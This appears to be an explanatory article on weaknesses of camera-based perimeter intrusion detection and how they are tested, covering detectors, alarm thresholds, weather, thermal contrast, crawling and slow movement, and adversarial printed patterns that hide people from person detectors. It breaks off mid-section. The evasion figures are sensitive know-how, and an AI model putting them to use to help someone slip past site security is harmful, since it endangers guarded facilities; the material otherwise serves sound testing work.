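# Weaknesses of camera-based perimeter intrusion detection and how they are tested

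## How does a camera system turn video into an intrusion alarm?

Camera-based perimeter intrusion detection uses outdoor cameras and software to raise an alarm when a person or vehicle enters ground where nobody should be. Power stations, prisons, military bases and industrial plants rely on it, often to watch a sterile zone, a strip between two fences that stays empty in normal operation. The software, known as video analytics, analyzes the pictures and raises alarms according to rules that an installer sets. A guard then looks at the pictures and decides whether to send someone. Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook on physical protection systems, in its chapter *Exterior Intrusion Sensors*, defines intrusion detection as taking place in an area protected by someone who can start a response, so an alarm that reaches nobody would not count.

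Sites use software because people are poor at watching still scenes. CPNI's *CCTV for CNI Perimeter Security guidance* (2017), written by the British government's advisers on protecting infrastructure, recommends shifts of only 20 minutes for staff who monitor camera feeds. Software does not tire, but many other steps come before and after it, and the system can miss an intrusion at any step.

### From light to pixels

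Suppose a man climbs the outer fence of a site at two in the morning and drops into the sterile zone, in view of a fixed camera. How he appears in the video depends on which wavelengths the camera records. A visible-light camera records light that bounces off him, so it needs lamps at night. A near-infrared camera records wavelengths just beyond red, which the eye cannot see, and usually has its own infrared lamp. A thermal camera needs no lamp because it records the heat radiation that his body and clothes give off, at far longer wavelengths.

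Each band has its own weaknesses. In *Perimeter Intrusion Detection by Video Surveillance*, a survey, Lohani, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2022) note that raindrops appear as thick stripes under near-infrared light and that near-infrared cameras attract insects and spiders. A thermal camera loses a person whose temperature matches the background, and by their estimate it costs at least six times as much as a colour camera. *PDIWS* (2023), which presents a set of thermal images for training intruder detectors, says thermal systems detect intruders easily in bad light and weather. This is fair for darkness but overstated for weather, because a person's temperature can still match the background.

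The lens projects the scene onto an image sensor, which turns it into a grid of pixels. CPNI asks that an intruder fill at least 10 percent of the screen height for a human to detect them. In *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems*, a technical guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Bowen, Sohinki and Potter (2017) estimate that a figure of that height may cover only 0.25 percent of the picture. In a high-definition frame of about two million pixels, only about 5,000 would show the intruder.

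Compression then discards fine detail to make the video small enough for a network to carry. How much this affects the alarm depends on where the analytics software runs. Bowen and colleagues describe software inside the camera, in a separate unit, or on a computer near the alarm station. Software inside the camera can analyze the picture before compression and send a short alarm message over the network. Software at the alarm station receives compressed video and can lose frames when the network is congested. Lohani and colleagues put the working range of most systems at 5 to 25 frames per second.

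### Motion detection and neural detectors

Older video analytics detect changes between frames. In the simplest version that Bowen and colleagues describe, the software stores one frame, compares the next with it, and raises an alarm if a further frame confirms that the brightness has changed. This method can raise the same alarm for a mouse as for a person.

Better versions learn what the background looks like. The software keeps a statistical record of each pixel's recent values, commonly as a mixture of several bell curves, so a pixel where a leaf flickers between light and dark counts as normal in both states. If a new value fits none of the curves, the software marks the pixel as foreground. It then groups neighbouring foreground pixels into a "blob" and checks the blob's size, speed and direction. A person covers many more pixels near the camera than far away, so the installer may have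 someone stand at three or four distances and record their height in the picture at each.

This method depends on contrast. Bowen and colleagues give the example of a person in a grey suit against a grey scene, who changes the brightness very little; a setting sensitive enough to detect the person overreacts to trivial changes in a bright scene. The system also has to keep updating the background, or every dusk would set off an alarm, but this can make other slow changes part of the background too.

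A neural detector recognizes objects by their appearance, using visual features it learned from many images in which people had marked persons, vehicles and animals. For each new frame, it returns a list of bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the objects it detects. Each box has a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes that score below a set threshold. The scores rank the boxes, but a score of 0.8 should not be read as being right eight times in ten unless someone has checked the scores against outcomes.

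A detector of this kind can ignore a moving branch that would trigger a motion detector, and it can detect a person who is standing still. However, it can miss people who do not look like those in its training images. Lohani and colleagues name crawling poses, partly hidden bodies and low light as hard cases. *A comprehensive overview of deep learning models for object detection from videos/images* (Zulfqar, Mehmood and Ali, 2026) still lists hidden objects and changing light among the challenges specific to surveillance.

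Lohani and colleagues argue that nobody can list every object that should cause an alarm, so a site should list the few things it allows, such as small animals, and treat everything else as a possible intruder. A detector trained on people and vehicles does the opposite and raises no alarm for anything outside those classes.

*Smart Surveillance* (2024) describes the older method, mixtures of bell curves, as still the standard way to separate moving objects from a static scene. Designers can also use motion detection to pick out regions and a neural network to classify them. This reduces unwanted alarms, but an alarm sounds only if both stages respond, so the system misses an intruder if either one fails.

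### From boxes to a guard's decision

The tracker links a person's boxes across frames into a path that shows where the person came from. Trackers commonly use a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position from its past position and speed. The tracker then matches the prediction with the nearest new box.

Tracking matters because many alarm rules require movement to last a minimum time. Lohani and colleagues report one system that waits for two seconds of movement towards the target, and another that requires three tracked frames. At five frames per second, two seconds is ten frames. If the detector finds the man in 80 percent of frames, and its misses are independent, the chance that it finds him in all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. The tracker therefore has to keep following him through frames where the detector misses him. If it loses him and starts a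 new path, the timer may restart.

Lohani and colleagues propose a formal definition in which a frame belongs to an intrusion if an object of an unauthorised class is moving during the protected hours and the centre of its bounding box is inside the protected area of the picture. They also allow other reference points, such as the bottom of the box. The choice matters because a person's feet mark where they are standing, while the centre of their box is higher in the picture and usually lines up with ground farther from the camera.

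Under this definition, the system sends an alarm only when the state changes from "no intrusion" to "intrusion". If a second person enters while the first is still in the zone, the system sends no new alarm, so the guard has to look for more than one person.

Manufacturers add further filters, for example to reject blobs too small for their position or paths too erratic for a walking person. Lohani and colleagues, some of whom work for a vendor, note that manufacturers prefer to keep this step confidential. When the system misses a test intruder, the operator may therefore be unable to tell which stage caused the miss.

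When the rule triggers an alarm, the guard sees a video clip. CPNI recommends that the system automatically show five seconds from before the alarm and ten from after it, with a live view on a second monitor. Bowen and colleagues consider a two-second delay between detection and display generally acceptable. The guard then decides what caused the alarm, a step that security engineers call assessment. Sandia National Laboratories' *Performance Testing of Interior Detection Systems* (2012), training material from a US government laboratory, measures detection time up to this decision rather than up to the alarm. The intruder can keep moving during this time, while the guards who will intercept him set off only after the decision.

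### Missed intruders against unwanted alarms

Probability of detection is the chance that a specified kind of intrusion, under specified conditions, produces an alarm. In its sensor course notes, Sandia National Laboratories (2015) warns that salesmen quote figures such as 0.97, and that a figure is useless without its test criteria because the result depends on the site and the intruder's abilities.

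A nuisance alarm has a real cause that is not an intruder, such as a fox, a shadow or blowing snow. A false alarm has no identifiable outside cause, and electronic faults are often suspected. CPNI and much of the research literature use "false alarm" for both, while the 2015 Sandia notes treat false alarms as a subset of nuisance alarms. The distinction matters because an alarm that nobody can explain might have been an intruder, as Sandia's *Security Technology Testing and Evaluation Manual* (Aragon, Baum and colleagues, 2021) points out.

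Acceptable rates differ more than one might expect:

- CPNI wants fewer than 10 alarms per kilometre per day for most perimeter systems.
- NRC's *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems*, in its 2011 edition, sets a design goal of at most one nuisance and one false alarm per zone per day.
- Aragon and colleagues give three nuisance alarms and one false alarm per outdoor sensor per day as typical maximums.

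If each zone or sensor covers 100 metres, the NRC goal allows 20 alarms per kilometre per day and the Sandia limits allow 40.

The threshold affects both the number of these alarms and the number of missed intruders. In a hypothetical test at a site with one kilometre of fence, testers stage 200 crossings, then run the system for a month with no intruders. The system scores each tracked object by the highest confidence of any of its boxes and raises an alarm if that score passes the threshold.

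| Threshold | Crossings with an alarm | Crossings missed | Probability of detection | Unwanted alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 196 | 4 | 0.98 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 190 | 10 | 0.95 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 170 | 30 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 120 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

At a setting of 0.5, the site misses one intruder in 20 and exceeds CPNI's ceiling on alarms. Raising the setting to 0.7 brings alarms well under the ceiling but increases the misses to three in 20. Only a setting between the two could detect 95 percent of intruders with fewer than ten alarms. If none does, the site may need a better camera position or a better detector. IFSEC Global reports that makers of outdoor sensors typically specify 99 percent detection and that buyers should not accept less than 95 percent, a minimum the site meets at 0.5 but not at 0.7.

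Real intrusions are so rare that nearly every alarm is unwanted at any of these settings. With a threshold of 0.7 and one intrusion a year, the guards would deal with about 1,100 alarms a year, of which at most one would be genuine. Researchers often report precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Precision can be very high on test footage full of staged intrusions, but that figure is a poor guide to precision at a fence where intrusions are rare.

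Installers usually tune the thresholds by hand. CPNI says this can take more than a year because some conditions occur only in certain seasons. It also warns that systems that learn to ignore recurring alarms can learn to ignore regular behaviour they should report.

### Detection as a product

An alarm is still not a decision. Aragon and colleagues, citing Garcia, therefore define the probability of detection for a complete system as a product:

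P(detection) = P(sensed) × P(transmitted) × P(correctly assessed)

The multiplication is valid if each factor counts only the crossings that passed the previous step. Suppose the invented site runs at a threshold of 0.5, where the analytics sense 95 percent of crossings. The network delivers 99 percent of those alarms in time, and guards correctly judge 90 percent of the alarms that reach them. The full system then detects 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 85 percent, of crossings, so it misses about three intruders in 20 even if it was sold as missing one.

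Suppose the manager now lowers the threshold to 0.3 to catch more people. The probability of sensing rises to 0.98, but the guards face 40 unwanted alarms a day and start to dismiss them quickly. If the probability of correct assessment drops to 0.75, the product of the two falls to about 0.73, so the more sensitive setting has made the site easier to enter. These figures are invented, but the effect is well known in the industry. Aragon and colleagues describe buyers whose new equipment produced so many alarms that effective detection went to zero.

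Sources use the same symbol for different quantities. The 2021 manual defines it as the product of three factors, the 2012 Sandia slides leave out transmission, and the 2015 notes apply the term to the sensor alone. Aragon and colleagues also explain that tests of a single component normally set transmission and assessment to 1, because neither is known before installation. A figure from such a test is therefore an upper limit on what the installed system can achieve under the same conditions.

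### Two vocabularies and three kinds of failure

Physical-protection engineers distinguish two ways to defeat a sensor, bypass and spoofing. Aragon and colleagues define bypass as avoiding the area the sensor covers, and spoofing as passing through that area without causing an alarm. A person therefore bypasses a camera by crossing outside its view, and spoofs it by crossing in full view without triggering an alarm, even if he sends it no false signal. Testers can map the places where bypass is possible fairly easily by walking the ground. Ways to spoof a sensor are harder to find because testers need to know how it works.

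In computer security, spoofing means feeding a system false input, such as a photograph held up to a face-recognition camera or a recording in place of live video. Machine-learning researchers use "adversarial" for input designed to make a model err, including patterns printed on clothing. Security engineers use "adversary" to mean the intruder. If a man walks past a detector in a jacket printed with such a pattern, a machine-learning researcher would call it an adversarial attack and a computer-security specialist would call it spoofing. The specialist would also call a replayed video feed spoofing, but many site managers would call it tampering. A contract that promises "resistance to spoofing" therefore needs to define the term.

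Sorting failures by cause avoids most of this confusion. Degradation is an unintended loss of performance, caused for example by fog, a dirty lens, a failed lamp or a bush that has grown into the view. Evasion is what an intruder does with his body, clothing, cover or route to keep a working system from raising an alarm. Corruption is interference with the camera, its view or its data that prevents the software from receiving a true picture, such as blinding the lens, turning the camera away or replacing the feed. Evasion differs from corruption in that the video still shows the scene accurately. A jacket with a printed pattern appears in the video as it is, while a replayed recording can show an empty strip when someone is crossing it.

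A system's average detection rate can overstate its chance of catching an intruder who chooses when to cross. Suppose a system detects 95 percent of crossings in clear weather and 60 percent in fog, and fog covers 5 percent of the year. Its average is about 93 percent, but an intruder who waits for fog has only a 60 percent chance of being detected.

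## How do light, weather, distance and cover reduce detection?

An intruder can wait for fog, which the site cannot control. Other conditions also help intruders, by interfering at different stages between the scene and the alarm. Darkness and fog degrade the image, while shadows, insects and a swaying camera pole add changes unrelated to an intrusion. Distance makes most of these problems worse because a person far from the camera covers few pixels.

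### Height in pixels against distance

A lens spreads a fixed angle over a fixed number of pixels, so a person twice as far away appears half as tall. A camera with 1,080 rows of pixels and a vertical view of 30 degrees covers a height of 2 × d × tan(15°), or about 0.54 × d metres, at a distance of d metres. The table compares the standard test target in CPNI's guidance, which is 1.6 metres tall, with a crawling person half a metre high.

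| Distance | Height the picture takes in | Standing target | Crawling person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 8.0 m | 215 pixels (20%) | 67 pixels (6%) |
| 30 m | 16.1 m | 107 pixels (10%) | 34 pixels (3%) |
| 60 m | 32.2 m | 54 pixels (5%) | 17 pixels (1.6%) |
| 100 m | 53.6 m | 32 pixels (3%) | 10 pixels (0.9%) |

With this lens, the standing target meets CPNI's minimum of 10 percent of screen height out to about 30 metres, but the crawling person does so only out to about nine metres. If the guard's monitor shows four cameras at once, each picture is half as high, so a standing person has to be within 15 metres to fill 10 percent of the screen's height. A longer lens extends the range but narrows the view, so CPNI expects a site to need several cameras with overlapping views.

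The 10 percent figure describes what people can see on a screen, and software has different limits. A sensor with twice as many rows puts twice as many pixels on the intruder without changing his share of the screen. CPNI notes that analytics on thermal video can respond when only a few pixels move, so the guard may receive an alarm about something he cannot make out.

A neural detector usually needs more pixels than that, because it has to recognize a shape. Many detectors also shrink each frame first, often to 640 pixels across, which cuts a 1,920-pixel-wide frame to a third of its width and height. The standing target at 60 metres then drops from 54 rows to 18, and the crawling person to fewer than six. A buyer should therefore ask how many pixels reach the detector as well as how many the camera records.

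### Darkness and glare

In dim light, random frame-to-frame variation in the number of photons reaching a pixel can hide an intruder. If a pixel collects N photons on average, this variation, or noise, is about the square root of N. Suppose wet grass sends 10,000 photons to a pixel and an intruder's jacket sends 10 percent fewer. The difference is 1,000 photons, ten times the noise of about 100. With a hundredth of the light, the difference and the noise are both about 10 photons, so a single pixel can no longer show the jacket reliably. Averaging over 100 pixels would restore the ten-to-one ratio, but a distant intruder may not cover that many.

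Cameras compensate for darkness in ways that degrade the image. Amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise, and averaging several frames or lengthening the exposure blurs anything that moves. A man running at 4.3 metres per second covers 17 centimetres during a 1/25-second exposure, which blurs him across about 12 pixels at 30 metres in the example above.

Noise makes every pixel fluctuate. Motion detection software adapts to this, so a person has to differ more from the background before the software counts their pixels as foreground. Noise also obscures the edges that mark out a head or a leg, so a neural detector's confidence score can fall below its detection threshold.

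CPNI asks for at least 3 lux along the perimeter, and 5 lux when the lighting is new. Lux is the unit of illumination, and a full moon gives well under 1 lux. CPNI also asks that the average level be no more than three times the minimum. Even lighting matters because a camera normally sets one exposure for the whole frame, so a bright patch under a lamp can leave the ground beyond it nearly black.

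Headlights and low sun can give a camera too much light. Each pixel can store only a limited charge, and once strong light fills it, the pixel records white regardless of what else is there. Some of the light also scatters inside the lens and spreads a pale haze over the surrounding picture. The automatic exposure then darkens the whole frame, which makes a person in an unlit part of it harder to distinguish from image noise. Deliberately dazzling the camera with a bright light has the same effects.

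Sweeping headlights change the brightness of much of the frame at once. Designers can make the software ignore such sudden, widespread changes, but it may then miss a person who moves during them.

### Fog and rain

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path, and they also scatter stray light towards the camera. In daylight, the contrast between a person and the background falls exponentially with distance. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains, which gives a simple formula:

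remaining contrast = 0.05^(distance / visibility)

In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a person 30 metres from the camera keeps about 41 percent of their contrast, and a person 60 metres away keeps about 17 percent. A system can therefore work normally at the near end of a camera's zone and miss people at the far end, even though a guard still sees a usable picture. At night, a lamp beside the camera makes this worse because it lights up the fog in front of the lens.

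Thermal cameras see through haze and thin fog better than visible-light cameras do. Thick fog blocks their view too, because many of its droplets are about as large as the wavelengths they record, roughly 8 to 14 thousandths of a millimetre. Rain adds moving streaks, and drops on the camera window blur parts of the image. Rain also tends to even out surface temperatures, and puddles can reflect heat from elsewhere in the scene.

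### Shadows, insects and swaying cameras

In clear weather, shadows of clouds and trees can cause false alarms because they cross the ground at about the speed of a person and change as many pixels. Tsifouti, Triantaphillidou and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of scene content parameters, compression, and frame rate*, tested four video analytics systems on footage of a sterile zone, including clips with no intruder. Most of the false alarms came from a clip in which shadows fell abruptly through the fence. CPNI recommends mounting lamps directly above the fence line, which reduces shadows at night but not in sunlight.

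Insects cause trouble because they fly close to the lens. An insect 5 millimetres long at 20 centimetres spans the same angle as a 1.6-metre person at 64 metres. If an infrared lamp sits beside the lens, the insect is also lit about 100,000 times as strongly as the person, because illumination falls with the square of distance. A motion detector therefore registers a large, bright, fast-moving object. A neural detector can often reject the insect by its shape, but a spider's web across the window degrades the picture for both kinds of detector.

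Camera shake makes the fixed background appear to move. In the example above, each degree of view covers 36 rows of pixels, so a pole that tilts by a tenth of a degree in the wind shifts the whole picture by three or four rows. Security Today (2010) points out that analytics have difficulty detecting whether an intruder has entered when the whole scene is moving, and recommends processing inside the camera to remove the shake.

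A neural detector that examines one frame at a time still works when the camera moves slightly, but the alarm rule may fail. If a camera mounted five metres up tilts by a tenth of a degree, its view of the ground 60 metres away shifts by about 1.3 metres, enough to put a person on the wrong side of a boundary drawn on the picture.

These disturbances mostly cause nuisance alarms, but they lead to missed intruders when the installer makes the system less sensitive or the guard stops looking. *Exterior field evaluation of new generation video motion detection systems* reports that older motion detectors had very high nuisance alarm rates outdoors because of weather, wildlife and changing light.

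Norman (2012), in *Assessment of video analytics for exterior intrusion detection applications*, reports that modern analytics improve greatly on older motion detectors, with better detection and lower nuisance alarm rates. Sandia National Laboratories ran one device for six months between September 2010 and April 2011, measured its probability of detection, and recorded the cause of each nuisance alarm. The evidence supports this progress, but it comes from a single device, and the trial missed high summer, when insects and vegetation are at their worst in many places.

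### Thermal contrast and the seasons

A thermal camera shows a person only to the extent that the heat radiated by their clothes and skin differs from that of the ground behind them. The outer surface of clothing is usually cooler than the skin and warmer than the air. Before dawn, the ground may be at 5°C and a jacket at 15°C, so the person appears bright. By a summer afternoon, sunlit asphalt can reach 45°C, and the same person appears dark. At some time in between, the person and the ground radiate equally and the contrast disappears. A mild evening can therefore give a poor picture even when the intruder wears ordinary clothes, while a cold night and a hot afternoon may both give good ones.

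Motion detection works whether a person is warmer or cooler than the ground, so it fails only when the two temperatures are close. A neural detector trained on bright figures against dark ground may also miss a person in the afternoon, when the contrast is strong again but the person appears darker than the ground.

In *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues recorded how much a thermal scene changes over time, using a fixed camera aimed at a harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. They collected 298 hours of video from eight months of the year, along with weather readings. In some of the footage, whether people looked brighter or darker than the background changed with the season. They then trained six models on images from February, when the mean temperature was about −0.5°C, and tested them on images from January, April and August. The August mean was about 17°C. Two of the models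 were object detectors, and the other four reconstructed or predicted frames, which software can use to flag unusual events.

Performance generally fell as the test month became less like February, though one of the models that flag unusual events stayed steady. Temperature and humidity affected performance most, followed by the change between day and night and how busy the scene was. Researchers call this gradual mismatch between training data and later conditions concept drift. Retraining the models on new pictures after detecting drift improved later performance by 25 percent on average.

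That average includes models not designed to detect people, so it does not mean 25 percent fewer missed intruders. The study also found no effect from rain or wind, but it can't rule one out because it covered only one harbour and most of the months had very little rain on average. Denmark's summers are also mild, so a site where the ground regularly reaches body temperature would be a harder test.

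*ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* used 1,689 two-minute clips from almost a full year, May 2020 to the end of April 2021, for a competition on keeping detectors reliable. *LTDv2* (Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the temperature, humidity and solar radiation for each clip, so a tester can sort a detector's misses by weather.

CPNI advises a thermal survey before purchase, because heat sources and conditions vary through the day and the year. An acceptance test on a January night is weak evidence of how the system will perform on a warm August evening, so the operator should repeat the test crossings when the ground and a clothed person are closest in temperature.

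### Compression and frame rate

Video compression saves data by copying most of each frame from earlier ones and storing only the larger differences. A faint, distant person produces small differences, which strong compression can discard. Noise makes this worse because the encoder uses data on random flicker, leaving less for the intruder.

The best evidence does not show that detection falls steadily as compression increases. *Image usefulness of compressed surveillance footage with different scene contents* (Tsifouti, 2016) describes in full the test that also revealed the problem with fence shadows. Tsifouti played 110 staged intrusions to four systems that had UK government approval. The systems received the original video, at 96 megabits per second, and versions compressed to between 2 megabits and 200 kilobits per second at 25 frames per second. They also received versions at five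 frames per second with proportionally less data. Each clip ran ten times.

Overall, compression did little harm to detection, even though the smallest version at the full frame rate held about 1/480 of the original data. One system performed worse at the strongest compression, but another performed better there, and a third did worse on the original video than on the compressed versions, possibly because compression removes some noise. The lower frame rate did more harm, and three of the four systems made fewer reliable detections with it. Scenes with an intruder running or close to the camera were among the most often affected, probably because the intruder crosses the view in few frames.

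Some intrusions raised an alarm in some playbacks of the same footage but not in others, so a single successful crossing in an acceptance test is weak evidence of reliable detection.

Mahendrarajah (2011), in *Investigation of the performance of video analytics systems with compressed video*, tested one approved system and found that detection did not fall linearly as compression increased. However, the alarms came later, and a test that only counts detections would not show this delay.

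These results are probably a favourable case. The makers had optimized the four systems in Tsifouti's test for this kind of footage, the intruders wore only white or green clothing, and the scene was a simple strip of grass with a fence. The video had 576 rows, about half as many as the camera in the example above. The same compression may not be harmless for a different detector or a cluttered scene. An operator can check by running the same staged crossings at two or three compression settings.

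### Crawling, running and partial cover

An intruder can choose how he moves as well as when, and how he moves has a larger measured effect on detection than compression does. In *Design and Performance Testing of an Integrated Detection and Assessment Perimeter System* (2012), Dabling, McLaughlin and Andersen had people approach a barrier in daylight in front of a commercial video analytics camera and recorded each person's contrast with the background as low, medium or high.

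| Approach | Contrast | Alarms | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, 6.4 m | Medium | 30 | 30 |
| Running, 14.6 m | Medium | 29 | 30 |
| Crawling on the belly, 5.5 m | Medium | 4 | 30 |
| Crawling on hands and feet, 5.5 m | Medium | 1 | 10 |
| Crawling on the belly, 5.5 m | High | 10 | 10 |
| Crawling on hands and feet, 5.5 m | High | 10 | 10 |

At medium contrast, a walker always caused an alarm and a crawler seldom did. Clothing and light cannot explain the gap, because in nine of the ten attempts on hands and feet, the system detected the tester when he stood up afterwards and walked back to the start. At high contrast, it detected all the crawlers as well, so the misses resulted from low posture and weaker contrast together. At 95 percent confidence, ten detections in ten attempts show only that the probability of detection is at least 74 percent.

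The paper describes the problem as a failure to classify crawlers with confidence, which suggests that the system may have detected movement without classifying it as human. A crawling person is low and long, like a dog or a fox, so filters that suppress alarms from animals can also suppress alarms from crawlers. A neural detector has a related problem if its training images mostly show upright people. Its manufacturer can add images of crawling people to the training set, and the UK's official test footage includes crawls and rolls, but neither covers every posture.

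Running also helped intruders avoid detection in some conditions. On low-contrast paths about 25 metres long, Dabling and colleagues obtained alarms for 38 of 40 walks but only 23 of 51 runs. The tracker has fewer frames in which to confirm a runner's path. However, a further ten runs on some of the same paths all raised alarms, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The same system raised alarms for only three of 16 attempts by an off-road buggy moving continuously across its view. It did better when vehicles drove towards or away from the camera.

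Partial cover can impair several steps of detection. If a bush hides a man's legs, a motion detector registers a smaller blob, which may fall below the minimum size for its position. A neural detector has fewer learned features to match, so its confidence score drops. If it still detects him, the bottom of his bounding box marks his waist instead of his feet, so the alarm rule may place him farther away than he is, possibly outside the protected area. CPNI warns that heavy vegetation along a fence disturbs video analytics and can hide an intruder.

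A fence can make a person harder to detect even when nothing stands between him and the camera. Dabling and colleagues note that their system had trouble picking out people who stood flush against the fence, where a person has little outline. They also had groups approach under a tarpaulin or behind a foam door. They concluded that some of the approaches they tried could get past the camera, although it did well when people tried to bridge the barrier with a ladder.

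These figures come from one product of about 2012, tested only by day because the lighting had failed. They do not predict how a current neural detector would score, but they show that a system can pass every walking test and still miss most people who crawl. Assessors should therefore report results separately for each posture and contrast level.

### Slow movement and unfamiliar shapes

A person who moves very slowly can evade motion detection because the software keeps updating its background. Suppose the software treats any change lasting 30 seconds as part of the scene, and a person's body covers half a metre of ground in his direction of travel. If he moves slower than about 1.7 centimetres per second, he covers each patch of ground for more than 30 seconds, and the software starts to absorb him into the background. At that speed he needs about ten minutes to cross a sterile zone ten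 metres wide. Real systems are harder to predict, since a moving hand or a change of posture can still trigger them. A longer update time would allow the software to detect slower people, but parked vehicles and shifted shadows would then cause alarms for longer.

A neural detector doesn't need movement, so it can find the same person in every frame. The alarm rule may still discard the detection if it requires a minimum speed or distance travelled. CPNI considers a very slow attack realistic enough to recommend that a guard look at every perimeter camera once every five minutes, even where alarms bring up the pictures automatically. If an intruder took ten minutes to cross, the guard would have about two chances to notice him, each lasting around five seconds.

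Testers at Sandia National Laboratories left several products running in mock perimeters for months, then tried to evade detection by walking slowly, crawling and moving in the lowest light available. The laboratory's *Sandia helps small security company thwart thieves* quotes a researcher who found that each vendor's technology behaved differently, so one product's results are a poor guide to another's.

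Unfamiliar shapes are mainly a problem for neural detectors. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) retells a story from Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a detector on Marines who walked around in front of it. They then placed a robot with the detector in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, and one walked up holding branches from a fir tree in front of him.

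This second-hand anecdote describes one informal exercise and gives no detection threshold or false alarm rate. A detector trained for longer, on more varied people, might well have recognized the somersaults. The box is a harder case because no person is visible for the detector to recognize, however well it is trained. A guard watching the screen would probably have found a moving box suspicious, because boxes do not move by themselves, but a detector that examines single frames cannot make that inference.

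A simple motion detector would probably have reacted to the box and the walking tree, because both change many pixels and the detector does not need a human shape. It would have been less useful against a person moving very slowly, whom a neural detector might find in any frame. Running the two side by side, with an alarm from either, would catch more of these intruders but also pass on the nuisance alarms of both. If motion detection instead picks the regions that the neural detector checks, the system can miss both the slow walker, whose region is never picked, and the man in the box, whom the neural detector rejects.

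## Can a printed pattern hide a person from a detector?

An adversarial pattern is a pattern computed by software to make a vision model err. It can hide a person from a detector while leaving his head, arms and legs visible, whereas the Marines under the cardboard box covered everything the detector could recognize. A guard watching the screen would still notice him, but the detector scores him below its threshold and returns no bounding box.

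In laboratory tests, printed patterns have made detectors miss the wearer in most video frames. The wearer usually stood within a few metres of the camera, and the pattern's designer usually had a copy of the detector. An intruder at a perimeter fence would find it harder to get that close to the camera or to obtain a copy of the detector, though obtaining a copy is easier than many buyers might assume.

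### How software computes a pattern

A neural detector turns pixel values into confidence scores through a long chain of arithmetic. To train one, engineers keep the pictures fixed and adjust the numbers inside the model, called weights, until the scores are right. The designer of an adversarial pattern keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pattern's pixels until the score for "person" is low. Software calculates whether a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the score, then changes all the pixels slightly to lower it, and repeats this many times.

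A pattern tuned to a single photograph would probably fail as soon as the wearer moved. Designers therefore use pictures of many people and apply random changes that imitate what happens when a camera films a printed object. In general form, the software looks for the pattern P that gives the lowest value of

L(P) = average of S(x, t(P)) + α × C(P) + β × V(P)

Here x is a picture of a person, and t is a random change to the pattern's angle, size, brightness or sharpness. The detection score S is the detector's highest confidence that the picture, with the pattern added, shows a person.

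The averaging favours patterns that work under many conditions. In an invented example, pattern A gives a score of 0.05 when the wearer faces the camera and 0.85 when he turns slightly, an average of 0.45. Pattern B gives 0.35 and 0.40, an average of about 0.38. The software selects B because its average is lower, although A is better from the front. With a threshold of 0.5, only B hides the wearer in both positions. The averages don't cover conditions that the designer left out.

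C measures how far the pattern's colours are from those a printer can produce. V, the smoothness term, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is low for broad areas of colour and high for fine speckle, which printing and filming tend to blur. The weights α and β determine how much of the drop in detection score the designer gives up for a pattern that prints well.

Researchers do not fully agree on why these patterns work. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most stable patterns work by breaking up local shapes. It cites newer experiments in which neural networks relied mostly on those shapes, whereas many researchers had assumed that networks recognize objects mainly by surface texture.

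### From a board to a whole garment

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used an objective of this form to design a patch about 40 centimetres square, which a person holds in front of the body. The patch targeted YOLOv2, from a widely used family of open-source detectors that find all the objects in a frame in a single pass. They pasted the patch digitally onto people in the Inria dataset, a standard collection of pedestrian photographs, and counted how many of the people detected in the original photographs were still detected with the patch.

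With the best patch, the detector found 26 percent of the people it found without a patch. With a patch of random noise, it found 87 percent, so covering part of the body accounts for about 13 of the 74 percentage points lost. Few later figures are as easy to interpret, because not every study tests a meaningless pattern for comparison.

YOLOv2 scores each box twice, once for whether it contains any object and once for the type of object. Lowering the first score hid people most effectively. When Thys and colleagues lowered only the second, the detector still found 78 percent of people. One patch that targeted both scores looked like a teddy bear, which is also one of the detector's classes. Such a patch could prevent an alarm at a site where the rule covers only people and vehicles, but a site that treats every unlisted object as suspicious, as Lohani and colleagues recommend, would still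 receive one.

The researchers also filmed people holding a printed copy of the patch and reported that it worked quite well, but they gave no success rate. The holder had to keep the patch in the right position. It also did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the picture and then classifies them.

A pattern printed on a shirt doesn't have to be held, but it distorts when the shirt wrinkles. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, filmed people walking in shirts printed with a checkerboard and measured how the squares moved. They added these distortions and a model of how printing alters colours to the random changes in the objective. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer.

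| Detector | Digital test | Printed shirt, all scenes | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% | 50% | 42% |

Without the model of wrinkles, the printed shirt's success rate against YOLOv2 fell from 57 to 37 percent. A shirt printed with a patch made by the 2019 board method had a success rate of only 18 percent. Posture also mattered, even at one to two metres from the camera. The new shirt succeeded in 63 percent of frames when the wearer ran in place but in 32 percent when he sat, because sitting hid part of the pattern.

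Xu and colleagues found that the shirt hid its wearer from the detector well up to 4 metres from the camera and 20 degrees off the direct view. Success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. They counted a person as detected only at a confidence of 0.7 or more. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would keep all of those detections and probably gain others, so the shirt would succeed less often there.

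When the wearer turns, the camera captures only part of a pattern printed on the chest. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), Hu, Huang and colleagues designed a repeating texture in which any large enough piece lowers the detector's score, and had a tailor make it into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Three people turned slowly two metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors. For each garment, the researchers labelled 192 frames and averaged the miss rate over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

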